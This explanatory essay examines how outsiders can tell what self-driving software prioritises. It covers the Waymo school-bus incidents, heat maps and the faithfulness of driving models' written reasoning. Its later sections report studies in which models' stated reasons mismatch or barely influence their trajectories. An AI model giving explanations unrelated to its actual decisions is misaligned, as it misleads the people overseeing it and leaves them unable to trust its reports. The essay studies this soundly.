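Leurent and Mercat gave their network a description of every vehicle. An end-to-end model starts from the sensor readings, so its attention weights may apply to patches of an image instead of named objects. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built its TransFuser network this way because a traffic light can matter to a car far from it, and a system may miss that if it combines camera and lidar data only by matching positions. TransFuser combines them with attention instead, and had 76% fewer collisions in simulation than the position-based method. But it may be unclear which object a high weight refers to, because a patch at the edge of the road could contain the woman's legs, the kerb and her shadow.

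Some recent end-to-end models build on vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one that also produces a trajectory. The model first compresses the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, one for every 28 by 28 pixels. With a more compact method, 288 tokens cover all the cameras at one moment. Compression on this scale discards detail, and training determines which. There is no confidence threshold to look up, as there would be in a conventional detector.

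The model then writes a short piece of reasoning and produces a trajectory for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA tested it on the road and measured a delay of 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 1.1 metres.

The written reasoning brings back a kind of list, but a more flexible one. For the training data, NVIDIA defined a fixed set of driving decisions, such as yielding or moving over slightly within the lane, but let labellers record as a cause anything that directly influenced the decision. A model trained this way could give a bin as its reason for moving over even though no engineer had created a category for bins.

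Labels that explain a driver's actions are partly guesswork. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) points out that the same motion can have different causes, so a recording of a car slowing down doesn't establish why the driver slowed. Its method uses vision-language models to generate possible reasons and keeps the one that best fits the scene and the motion. It uses language only offline, to supervise training, so the car produces no explanation on the road that a passenger could ask to see.

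A model that writes out its reasons for driving a certain way may still act on different ones. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models on street scenes from Boston and Singapore. It sorted visible objects into three roles. Removing an "active" object would change how the car drives. A "dormant" object makes no difference now but could after a single plausible move, like the woman at the kerb if the car would pass her at the same speed anyway. A "distractor" has no plausible effect.

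The best model answered 70.6% of questions about these roles correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four of the 13 models did worse than guessing. The driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points less accurate on distractors than on active objects, which suggests they tend to treat conspicuous things as causes. An AI model drafted the role labels and human reviewers corrected 46% of the scene descriptions, but a later audit of 365 questions found errors in under 1%.

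How well a model answered questions had little relation to how accurately it planned its trajectory. Across all 13 models, the correlation between trajectory error and correct answers was only −0.1, and the model with the most accurate trajectories, off by an average of 0.68 metres, came seventh on the questions. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the same NVIDIA family, with texts that prescribed contradictory behaviour, and its trajectory stayed the same. A single scene shows only that this can happen, but that is enough to show that the text is not a reliable list of what the car responds to.

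Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, uses a mixture of these designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its main model pass each other structured information, such as objects and road elements, along with embeddings. Embeddings are unlabeled lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. An engineer can still print the object list, but it doesn't include everything that reaches the planner. The bin could be missing from the list and still affect the trajectory through the embeddings.

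The system also includes a vision-language model for rare situations. If a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, to use Waymo's example, this model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control on their own, so faster networks handle the immediate driving. Waymo trains the networks in the car to reproduce the behaviour of larger ones, so the car's priorities are a further round of training removed from what the developers intended.

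Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using fewer, larger models so that "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". This fairly describes an attention architecture that training has largely settled. Waymo still rejects pure end-to-end systems on the grounds that it is hard to understand how they reach decisions, and they are indeed hard to inspect. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, since even the best models hallucinate. He was talking about Waymo's rivals, however, and the company's post gives no measurements comparing the two designs.

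### How an override layer reacts to what the planner ignored

An override layer applies its own test to the situation, independently of the planner's weights. Suppose the wind blows a bin into the lane 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. The planner has no category for bins, or gives them very little weight as a result of its training, so it selects a trajectory straight through the bin. The override layer brakes if the lidar detects anything solid in the car's path within 15 metres. The car needs about 10 metres to brake, so it stops in time if the layer responds within about 0.45 seconds. An engineer who examined only the planner would find no sign that the car reacts to bins.

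The layer can catch what the planner ignored only if it uses different rules or different information. Different rules are enough if the bin is on the object list and the planner gave it a low weight. If perception left the bin off the list, a layer that reads the same list will also miss it, and only separate access to the sensors can help. The Volvo in Tempe had a separate safety system with its own radar, but Uber had switched it off.

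Waymo describes its override layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. However, Waymo explained in 2025 that the model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so an error in that model could affect both the proposal and the check. The layer's protection depends on what else it receives, and Waymo does not say in either post whether the layer reads the sensors directly.

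Some designs apply the safety rules before the planner chooses a trajectory. The filter used by Phan-Minh and colleagues discards any trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the road user ahead if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly. The planner never scores the discarded trajectories, so its scores don't show what the filter removed.

An override layer is usually cruder than the planner. A rule about solid objects can stop the car for a bin in the lane, but it won't slow the car beside a parked van in case a child is behind it. If the rule is sensitive enough to catch every bin, it may also make the car brake hard for a drifting plastic bag when another car is close behind.

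## Why watching the car does not reveal its priorities

The woman at the kerb sees only what the car does, and many different sets of priorities could produce the same behaviour.

### Many weights fit the same manoeuvre

In the invented cost example, the car slows for her whenever its risk weight is above 600. Even an observer who knows all the other numbers learns only that the weight is above 600 when the car slows. It could be 601 or 60,000. Watching the car slow in the same situation on a hundred more mornings adds no information, because it would slow every time with any weight in that range.

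Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) proved a general version of this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered an agent that moves between a fixed number of states and tries to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is cost with the sign reversed. They then worked out which reward functions would make the observed behaviour the best available. A reward function qualifies if, for every alternative action a,

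(P_o − P_a) V ≥ 0

P_o and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative, respectively. V lists the long-run reward the agent would collect from each state if it kept behaving as observed. The condition requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

Like the threshold of 600, these inequalities only set bounds, and infinitely many reward functions satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. These criteria are sensible, but the researcher chooses them, and they provide no information about the agent.

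### What staged situations can narrow down

A tester can narrow down w_r by varying the hazard. In the cost example, slowing adds a penalty of 9, so the car slows if w_r multiplied by the reduction in risk is more than 9. Slowing for the original hazard reduces the risk by 0.015, so the car slows if w_r is above 600. For a milder hazard, with a reduction of 0.010, w_r must be above 900. If the car slows for the first hazard but not the second, w_r lies between 600 and 900. A third hazard, with a reduction of 0.012, has a threshold of 750, so testing it halves the range. Ten tests chosen this way would shrink the width of the range from 300 to about 0.3.

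Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a small number of experiments can recover an agent's rewards as fully as is theoretically possible. But their experimenter can decide what every action leads to, and someone testing a car on a closed road with a mannequin has much less control.

The tester also has to know how much the car's software estimates that slowing will reduce the risk. Suppose the true reduction is 0.015. One car always estimates the reduction correctly and has a risk weight of 800. Another always estimates twice the true reduction and has a weight of 400. The risk term is 12 for both cars, so both slow. The second car's overestimate always cancels out its lower weight, so the two cars would behave identically for every other hazard, and the tester could not distinguish them however many hazards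 they staged.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that if an agent may make mistakes, its behaviour alone can't separate what it is trying to achieve from how well it pursues it, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. For a self-driving car, this means that someone who sees it pass too close to a pedestrian can't tell whether the software underestimated the danger to her or gave that danger too little weight. Fixing the first fault would mean improving perception or prediction, while fixing the second would mean changing the planner's priorities.

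A tester can sometimes distinguish poor detection from low priority by changing only how visible an object is. If a car slows for a mannequin in plain view but not for the same mannequin half hidden by a van, poor detection is the likelier explanation, although the planner may also treat half-hidden people differently. But testers can vary only the conditions they have thought of. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in December 2025 when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Someone who had watched the cars only at working lights would have had little reason to predict this.

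### Cues that merely accompanied braking

The cost example assumes that the car slows because of the risk to the woman. A trained network may instead be responding to something that happened to appear with her, like the bins on narrow streets. Suppose that when drivers in the training recordings braked for pedestrians, they were nearly always following a car that had braked first. The network could learn to respond to the brake lights ahead. It would then seem to give way to pedestrians in traffic, and the error would show only when the woman stepped out in front of it on an empty street.

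Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine (2019) called this kind of error causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They illustrated it with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light in its training images can predict braking almost perfectly from the light alone. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it has no cue to start braking.

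Researchers trained networks to imitate skilled play in simple simulated tasks, including three Atari games, one of which is a car race. In one version of each game, they added the player's previous action to the picture as a number. Players often repeat an action from one moment to the next, so the number helped predict what they would do. Networks that received it predicted the recorded actions about as well as networks without it, or better, but scored much lower when they played the game themselves. During their own play, the number showed their own last action, so copying it repeated their mistakes.

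To fix this, the researchers trained a network that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by trying them out in the game or asking an expert. Both methods require control over the network or access to someone who knows the correct action, and a bystander has neither.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018), by Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo, explains that a driving network given the car's recent motion could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, as it always would be in recordings of human drivers. With the network in control, nothing would start the slowing, and the car would drive past the sign. The engineers hid the past motion in half of the training examples so that the network had to use the rest of the scene.

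*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) found a related fault in simulated cars that stopped and then failed to set off again. In the recordings used for training, a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next moment, as at a red light, so the network had learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Someone watching such a car wait at a junction might mistake this fault for caution.

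Researchers disagree about why the network fails. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that the network's own actions lead it into situations that differ from the training data, and that this, rather than confusion about causes, explains the failures. It says practice in a simulator can often correct the problem without more help from an expert. The disagreement matters to developers choosing a remedy, but both explanations imply that correct behaviour in familiar conditions gives an outside observer only weak evidence of what the network responds to.

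### Reading the car as if it had a driver

Pedestrians usually rely on years of practice at reading human drivers rather than reasoning about cost functions, and some of what they have learned doesn't apply to a self-driving car.

The direction of a driver's eyes and head is informative because sharpest vision covers only about 2 degrees of a visual field more than 200 degrees wide, according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review of research on where drivers look. Gaze also partly reflects priorities. For example, drivers check the speedometer more often when holding a steady speed matters more than following the car in front.

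Even so, a driver's gaze does not reliably show what she has noticed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe "looked but failed to see" errors, in which a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it anyway. People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes, and experienced drivers can keep to their lane using peripheral vision alone. A driver can detect a group of people at the kerb out of the corner of her eye without being able to identify them.

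Pedestrians about to cross often make eye contact with the driver or wait for a signal. Rasouli and Tsotsos explain that this assures them that the driver has seen them and will therefore slow down or stop. This inference assumes that a driver who has seen a person doesn't want to hit her, which is so safe to assume of human drivers that hardly anyone thinks about it.

A pedestrian can look at a human driver for signs that the driver has seen her and will stop, but a self-driving car gives her no comparable evidence. A spinning lidar turns at the same rate whether or not anyone is nearby. A person in the driver's seat who looks straight at her may have no part in the driving, and a passenger looking at a phone could make her wait for a car that has already planned to stop. Even if the software has detected her, what it does next depends on its predictions and weights.

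A car's behavior also doesn't show that it understands a situation as a human driver would, though people may assume so. A human driver who stops for a school bus knows that children may be crossing and that she should wait until they have finished. If an autonomous car stops in the same place, an observer learns only that something made it stop.

### Software that changes, and companies that don't explain it

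Experience with a particular car can also go out of date overnight. In *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021), one developer explains that the vehicles themselves don't learn. They record data and send it to the company, which does the learning on its own computers and sends the results back to the cars as new software. A pedestrian who has crossed safely in front of these cars every morning for a year may be relying on experience with software that none of them still runs, and there may be no visible sign on the car that it has changed.

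Commercial secrecy also hides information that could explain a car's behaviour. Tennant and Stilgoe found that companies' detailed maps are normally proprietary and that developers regard their approaches to mapping as a competitive advantage. A former employee of one company said that if wind has knocked a traffic light to one side, so that it no longer matches the map, the car may stop. Anyone behind it at the junction would need the map to work out why.

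### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Many of the cars slowed or stopped, then drove on. Video recorded the behaviour in detail, and two federal agencies investigated, so outsiders had unusually good evidence for determining whether the cars had failed to detect the signals or had given them too little weight.

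The first case to attract federal attention took place in Atlanta on 22 September. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that the car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. If so, the car had presumably stopped for the bus as an obstacle.

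In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and gave a different explanation for the wider pattern. Its account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered cars that were already stopped or stopping for a school bus. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could calculate that it might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path. The remedy was to stop the software from prioritizing clearing the path over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

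A change in prediction triggered this problem, though it sounds like a fault in the weights. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles already existed, but the cars began driving on only after a software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions led the system to conclude that it was blocking a vehicle when it should have waited. Before that release, someone could have watched a Waymo car wait correctly at every school bus in the city without discovering that another priority could override the stop.

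A staged test might have exposed the conflict. A tester could have placed a car where it had a clear view of the bus's signals, first in the bus's path and then out of it. If the car drove on only when it was blocking the bus, failure to see the stop arm would probably not explain why. But the tester would have needed to suspect that blocking the bus mattered, and other priority vehicles nearby could have affected the result.

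The Atlanta case remains ambiguous even with the recall report. Waymo traced the first known instance of the fault to 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident. But Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph, while the regulator described one that stopped, and the documents don't establish whether this was the same car. If it was, Waymo has given two explanations for the car's behavior, one about what it noticed and one about what it prioritized, and both could be true.

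Waymo installed the software fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter sent to the company on 20 November, reported 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district reasonably concluded from what it could see that the updates weren't working as intended, but some of those five cars may not have received the new software yet, and the district couldn't tell from the videos whether they had.

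The regulator also wanted more than video. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for footage of each incident along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. If these didn't fully explain the driving, Waymo was to add views of "perception, planning, or other elements" that had influenced the decision. The request also covered the role of remote assistance staff, who advise the cars from a distance.

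NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin after the remedy. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the arms still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car.

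A bystander would have seen much the same behaviour as in the recall, with a car stopping for a bus and then driving on too soon. But the immediate trigger was a wrong answer from a person more than a thousand miles away. The car's query suggests that its software had detected a possible school bus but had not identified the signals with certainty. The preliminary findings do not specify whether it detected the stop arms, or what it would have done without an answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

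*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reported that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Trouble recognizing the signals may have been part of the remaining problem. Lung and Carlson reported that Waymo had met the district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". But it would be sensible to collect such data whatever the cause, so the meeting doesn't show that the cars were misreading the lights.

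Failures were also rare enough for casual observers to miss. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in*. If one encounter in 1,000 went wrong (a hypothetical rate), a person who watched 100 would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

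In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the company said the remedy was fully installed, so cars still waiting for the update can't account for those incidents. The inquiry will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The regulator has not found that the remedy failed, and the January case shows that a car could pass a bus for a reason the recall hadn't addressed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a small news site's article on the regulator's filing, reported that the total number of incidents is confidential.

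Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. The first event in Waymo's recall report never led to a citation.

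## Heat maps and written explanations of driving decisions

A car's behaviour can be consistent with many different priorities, so researchers have looked inside the software for evidence that people can read. One form is the heat map, which colours the regions of a camera image that some method credits with influencing the network's output. Some driving models also produce a written reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the kerb", along with a trajectory.

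Heat maps and written explanations can both look right and be wrong. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the decision, while a plausible one only has to convince the reader. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew this distinction and argued that researchers often confuse the two, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a network's output among its inputs. A heat map that highlights a woman at the kerb would seem plausible to almost anyone, because a careful driver would look at her, but that plausibility is not evidence that the network based its decision on her.

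### Drawing a map from attention weights

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an early heat map for driving. The network took images from one front camera, shrunk to 160 by 80 pixels, and predicted how sharply the human driver was steering. Its first layers turned each image into a grid of 20 by 10 cells, with 64 numbers describing each cell. An attention layer then gave each of the 200 cells a weight. It used the same softmax function as a planner's attention layer, which makes the weights sum to 1, so the average weight was 0.005. The network multiplied each cell's numbers by its weight before predicting the steering. Kim and Canny drew the map by enlarging the grid of weights eightfold to match the image, blurring it and colouring the highest weights red.

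The study used three datasets with about 16 hours of driving in California. Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably less accurate. On the Comma.ai recordings, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees without it.

The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, but also trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny explain that the attention layer has to pass along anything that might matter, and later layers determine whether it does. A red patch therefore means only that the network passed that part of the image to those layers.

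The maps also look more precise than they are. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels on the map, but the filter sizes in the paper imply that its values depend on an area of about 61 by 61 pixels, three quarters of the image's height. So a highlight over the woman could come from the van beside her.

Kim and Canny added a filter to find out which highlighted regions affected the network's steering prediction. They scattered 500 points over the image, with more where the weights were high, and grouped nearby points into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time, ran the network again and removed the blob from the map if the prediction didn't get worse. This removed 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on a smaller set from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley. They give no figure for the Udacity recordings, which made up half of the driving time and included many turns at junctions.

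More than half of the highlighted regions in the two reported datasets therefore failed the researchers' test. That share may be too high, because the network could follow either of two lane markings and steer just as well when one is covered. It may also be too low, because a black patch is unusual and could affect the steering wherever it is placed.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

Researchers in language processing soon argued about the same question. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace examined networks that classified texts and answered questions about them. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the answer. With the rest of a trained network held fixed, Jain and Wallace also often found very different attention weights that gave almost the same answer,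 which makes it hard to claim that the original weights explain the answer.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them for every text with one learned rule. They trained whole networks to match the original answers with different weights, and found this harder. On some tasks, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as learned attention, so those tasks could not settle the question. A simpler network did better with the original network's weights than with the alternative ones, which showed that the original weights carried information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation, since a plausible account need not be the only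 possible one.

The stricter standard seems right for a driving investigation. An investigator wants to know whether the woman affected the braking, and a weight can't show that if it could have been quite different without changing the braking. Kim and Canny's results include a mild version of this problem. They trained networks with three settings of a penalty that spreads attention across the image, and the maps looked different although the steering errors were nearly the same. These were separate networks, so each map could still be accurate for its own network.

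### Drawing a map from gradients

Many networks have no attention layer whose weights correspond to parts of the image. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes heat maps from gradients instead. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a number inside the network rose slightly.

Suppose the output of interest is a score y for braking. The network's last convolutional layer, the last one that still keeps track of positions in the image, produces a set of grids called feature maps. Each feature map A_k shows where the network found some learned pattern. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of y for every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get one weight, a_k, for the whole map. It then combines the maps:

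heat = max(0, a_1 A_1 + a_2 A_2 + …)

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image.

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and their values in the woman's cell are 4 and 1, her heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If the values in the bin's cell are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, which the formula replaces with zero. The bin would look irrelevant on the map even though it lowered the braking score. A gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. If the braking score has already reached its maximum, the woman's gradient may be close to zero even though she is the reason the score is so high.

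Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several gradient methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation and a variant called Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps even with the higher layers randomised. Those maps looked convincing because people recognise outlines, but they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using the network.

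A method that fails this check is useless for explaining a decision, but passing it means only that the method's maps depend on the network, and they may still highlight the wrong thing.

### How a deletion test separates plausible from faithful

A deletion test uses a heat map to make a prediction. If the map attributes most of the output to a region, removing that region should change the output a lot.

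In an invented example, an image shows a woman and a bin, and the car plans to slow by 15 km/h, mainly in response to the bin. Heat map A attributes most of the slowdown to the woman, and heat map B to the bin. A tester removes the woman and the bin from the image in turn and measures how much of the slowdown disappears each time.

| Removed from the image | Map A predicts | Map B predicts | Slowdown actually lost |
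|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 12 km/h | 2 km/h | 1 km/h |
| Bin | 3 km/h | 13 km/h | 14 km/h |

Map A is more plausible, but it is wrong by 11 km/h both times. Map B looks like a mistake but is wrong by only 1 km/h. The usual score, infidelity, is the average of the squared errors, which is 121 for map A and 1 for map B.

The score depends on which changes the tester makes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a tension between accuracy on the exact image the network received and average accuracy across altered versions of it. An accident investigator presumably cares most about the exact image, while a certifier may prefer the average. A second common measure, max-sensitivity, is how much a map can change when the input changes slightly. It needs careful interpretation because a map that ignored the network altogether could be perfectly stable.

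The tester also has to fill the hole that a deleted object leaves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used image-editing models to fill it with realistic background. They asked five people to rate three such models, and chose the one that also removed the object's shadows and reflections. They discarded any edited scene that still showed traces of the object, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights. This avoids the problem with Kim and Canny's black patches, but it takes far more work.

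By 2026, some researchers were treating attention weights mainly as a baseline to beat. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) compares them with a map built from interventions (deliberate changes to the input) in vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements. The study altered background regions that should not matter, across 1,000 episodes, and checked whether the map changed along with the model's action. Changes in the intervention-based map correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the type of alteration. The old dispute over attention remains unresolved in general, but a deletion test can settle it for a particular map and network, which is what an investigator needs.

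Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of the image influenced the network. Highlighting over a woman doesn't show whether the network detected a pedestrian, an obstacle or a patch of bright cloth. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a heat map may not satisfy the engineers building the steering system.

### How driving models learn to give reasons

A written explanation can name an object and connect it to the manoeuvre. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* describes how a model learns to write such explanations. Labellers first watch two seconds of video, usually ending about half a second before the car changes its behaviour, and mark everything that might matter to the driver's decision. They then watch the next six seconds, identify the driver's first decision about speed and first decision about direction, and write a sentence linking those decisions to the causes they marked.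 This order prevents them from citing something that had not yet happened when the driver decided. Human labellers check roughly a tenth of the data, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

The model first learns to imitate these sentences. NVIDIA then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reasoning that another AI model grades highly and for reasoning that matches the trajectory. NVIDIA claims that this stage improved the match by 37%. However, Manalu and colleagues say the downloadable version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning, so the figure may not apply to it. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) takes a different approach, in which a model fills in structured fields that fixed rules can compare with its final action.

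A model trained on these sentences learns to write what an onlooker would write about a human driver. Its explanations may not describe what produced its own trajectory.

### Comparing the reason with the trajectory

The simplest check is whether the car plans to do what its sentence describes. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of sentences and trajectories from the newer Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged the sentences without looking at the trajectories. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match their trajectories.

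Mismatched trajectories were unsafe more often (seven of 26) than matched ones (two of 74). The researchers chose the sample for variety, and one annotator labelled most of it, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary driving.

Manalu and colleagues used a cruder test on more scenes. They took model-generated sentences that described an upcoming move to the left or right, and checked which side the model's trajectory ended on. For a model called AutoVLA, the trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in only 71 of 155, slightly below chance.

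The result for Alpamayo probably exaggerates the problem, because its sentences often describe a small move within the lane. If the road bends right, a car that moves half a metre left in its lane will still end up well to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor to deal with this confusion. Its AI judges spotted mismatches better when they had the trajectory's position relative to the lane as well as its raw coordinates. Their scores rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

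Even if a model's written reasons always matched its actions, that would not prove that they influenced the driving. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION, a model that describes the scene, lists important objects and recommends an action. The paper found that ORION's reasons had almost no effect on its actions, although in driving simulations its recommended changes of speed agreed with those actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard.

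The researchers then replaced ORION's text and found that the text influenced the trajectory, but not through its meaning. They took one explanation that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned path at 82% of the steps, by 0.44 metres on average over three seconds. Shuffling the explanation's words into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it.

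### Rewriting the reason

Replacing the reasoning text is the written equivalent of a deletion test, and its results for Alpamayo 1.5 appear to conflict. Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory reasons did not change the model's path in one scene. Nguyen and colleagues, however, call its reasoning strongly causal. Manalu and colleagues tested it and three other models, and conclude that reasoning and behaviour are weakly coupled.

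The measurements behind the last two conclusions differ less than the wording suggests. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a pedestrian or a car into drives on an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel 0.35 to 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds. These reductions added up, and after about six seconds of simulated driving with the sentence about a car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. An instruction to accelerate had a small effect in the opposite direction.

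Manalu and colleagues reversed or swapped the decision stated in the model's own sentence. This moved the trajectory by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres, after subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording. They call this effect weak because blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 metres, about five to seven times as much. Nguyen and colleagues instead compared the effect with no change at all.

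Alpamayo also learned from real video, whereas Nguyen and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial graphics. They expect the model to rely more on its text when it has difficulty processing the images, so they treat the effects they measured as upper limits. They also placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted the message that the road was clear. The message's influence on the car depended on how conspicuous the obstacle was. It seems most likely that Alpamayo 1.5's written reasons have some influence on its driving and that clear images can override them.

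For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with filler had a much larger effect than changing its meaning. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rewording its original sentence. AutoVLA's trajectories nearly always went in the direction its text stated, so trajectories can match the text even when its meaning hardly matters.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images, removing an object that the model had cited as its reason. The model's new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the object, which shows that they responded to the scene, but the planned trajectories did not always change with them. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right to avoid a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left, but planned almost the same path as before.

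*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 by disturbing its camera images in eight ways, including fog and changes in lighting. The disturbances that changed the model's written reason most often also caused the largest trajectory errors, with a correlation of 0.99. A changed reason could therefore be a useful warning sign while the car is driving. But fog can damage the reason and the trajectory independently, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

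### Why a fluent reason can be unrelated to the decision

In many driving models that write explanations, the information that shapes the trajectory does not have to pass through the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the text and the trajectory both come from the same visual features, and the trajectory doesn't depend on the text. If those features register a pedestrian, the model can write "slow for the pedestrian" and also slow down, even though the sentence didn't cause the slowing. One practical reason for such designs is that writing out long reasoning takes too much time on the road. ORION's planner receives a compressed summary instead of the words. Alpamayo's planner does use the text, but it also has the images.

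*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that driving models learned to rely on text supplied alongside the images as a shortcut, and that their written reasoning was a by-product. When the researchers falsified this text for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, it described the scene correctly but still planned a path that fitted the false information.

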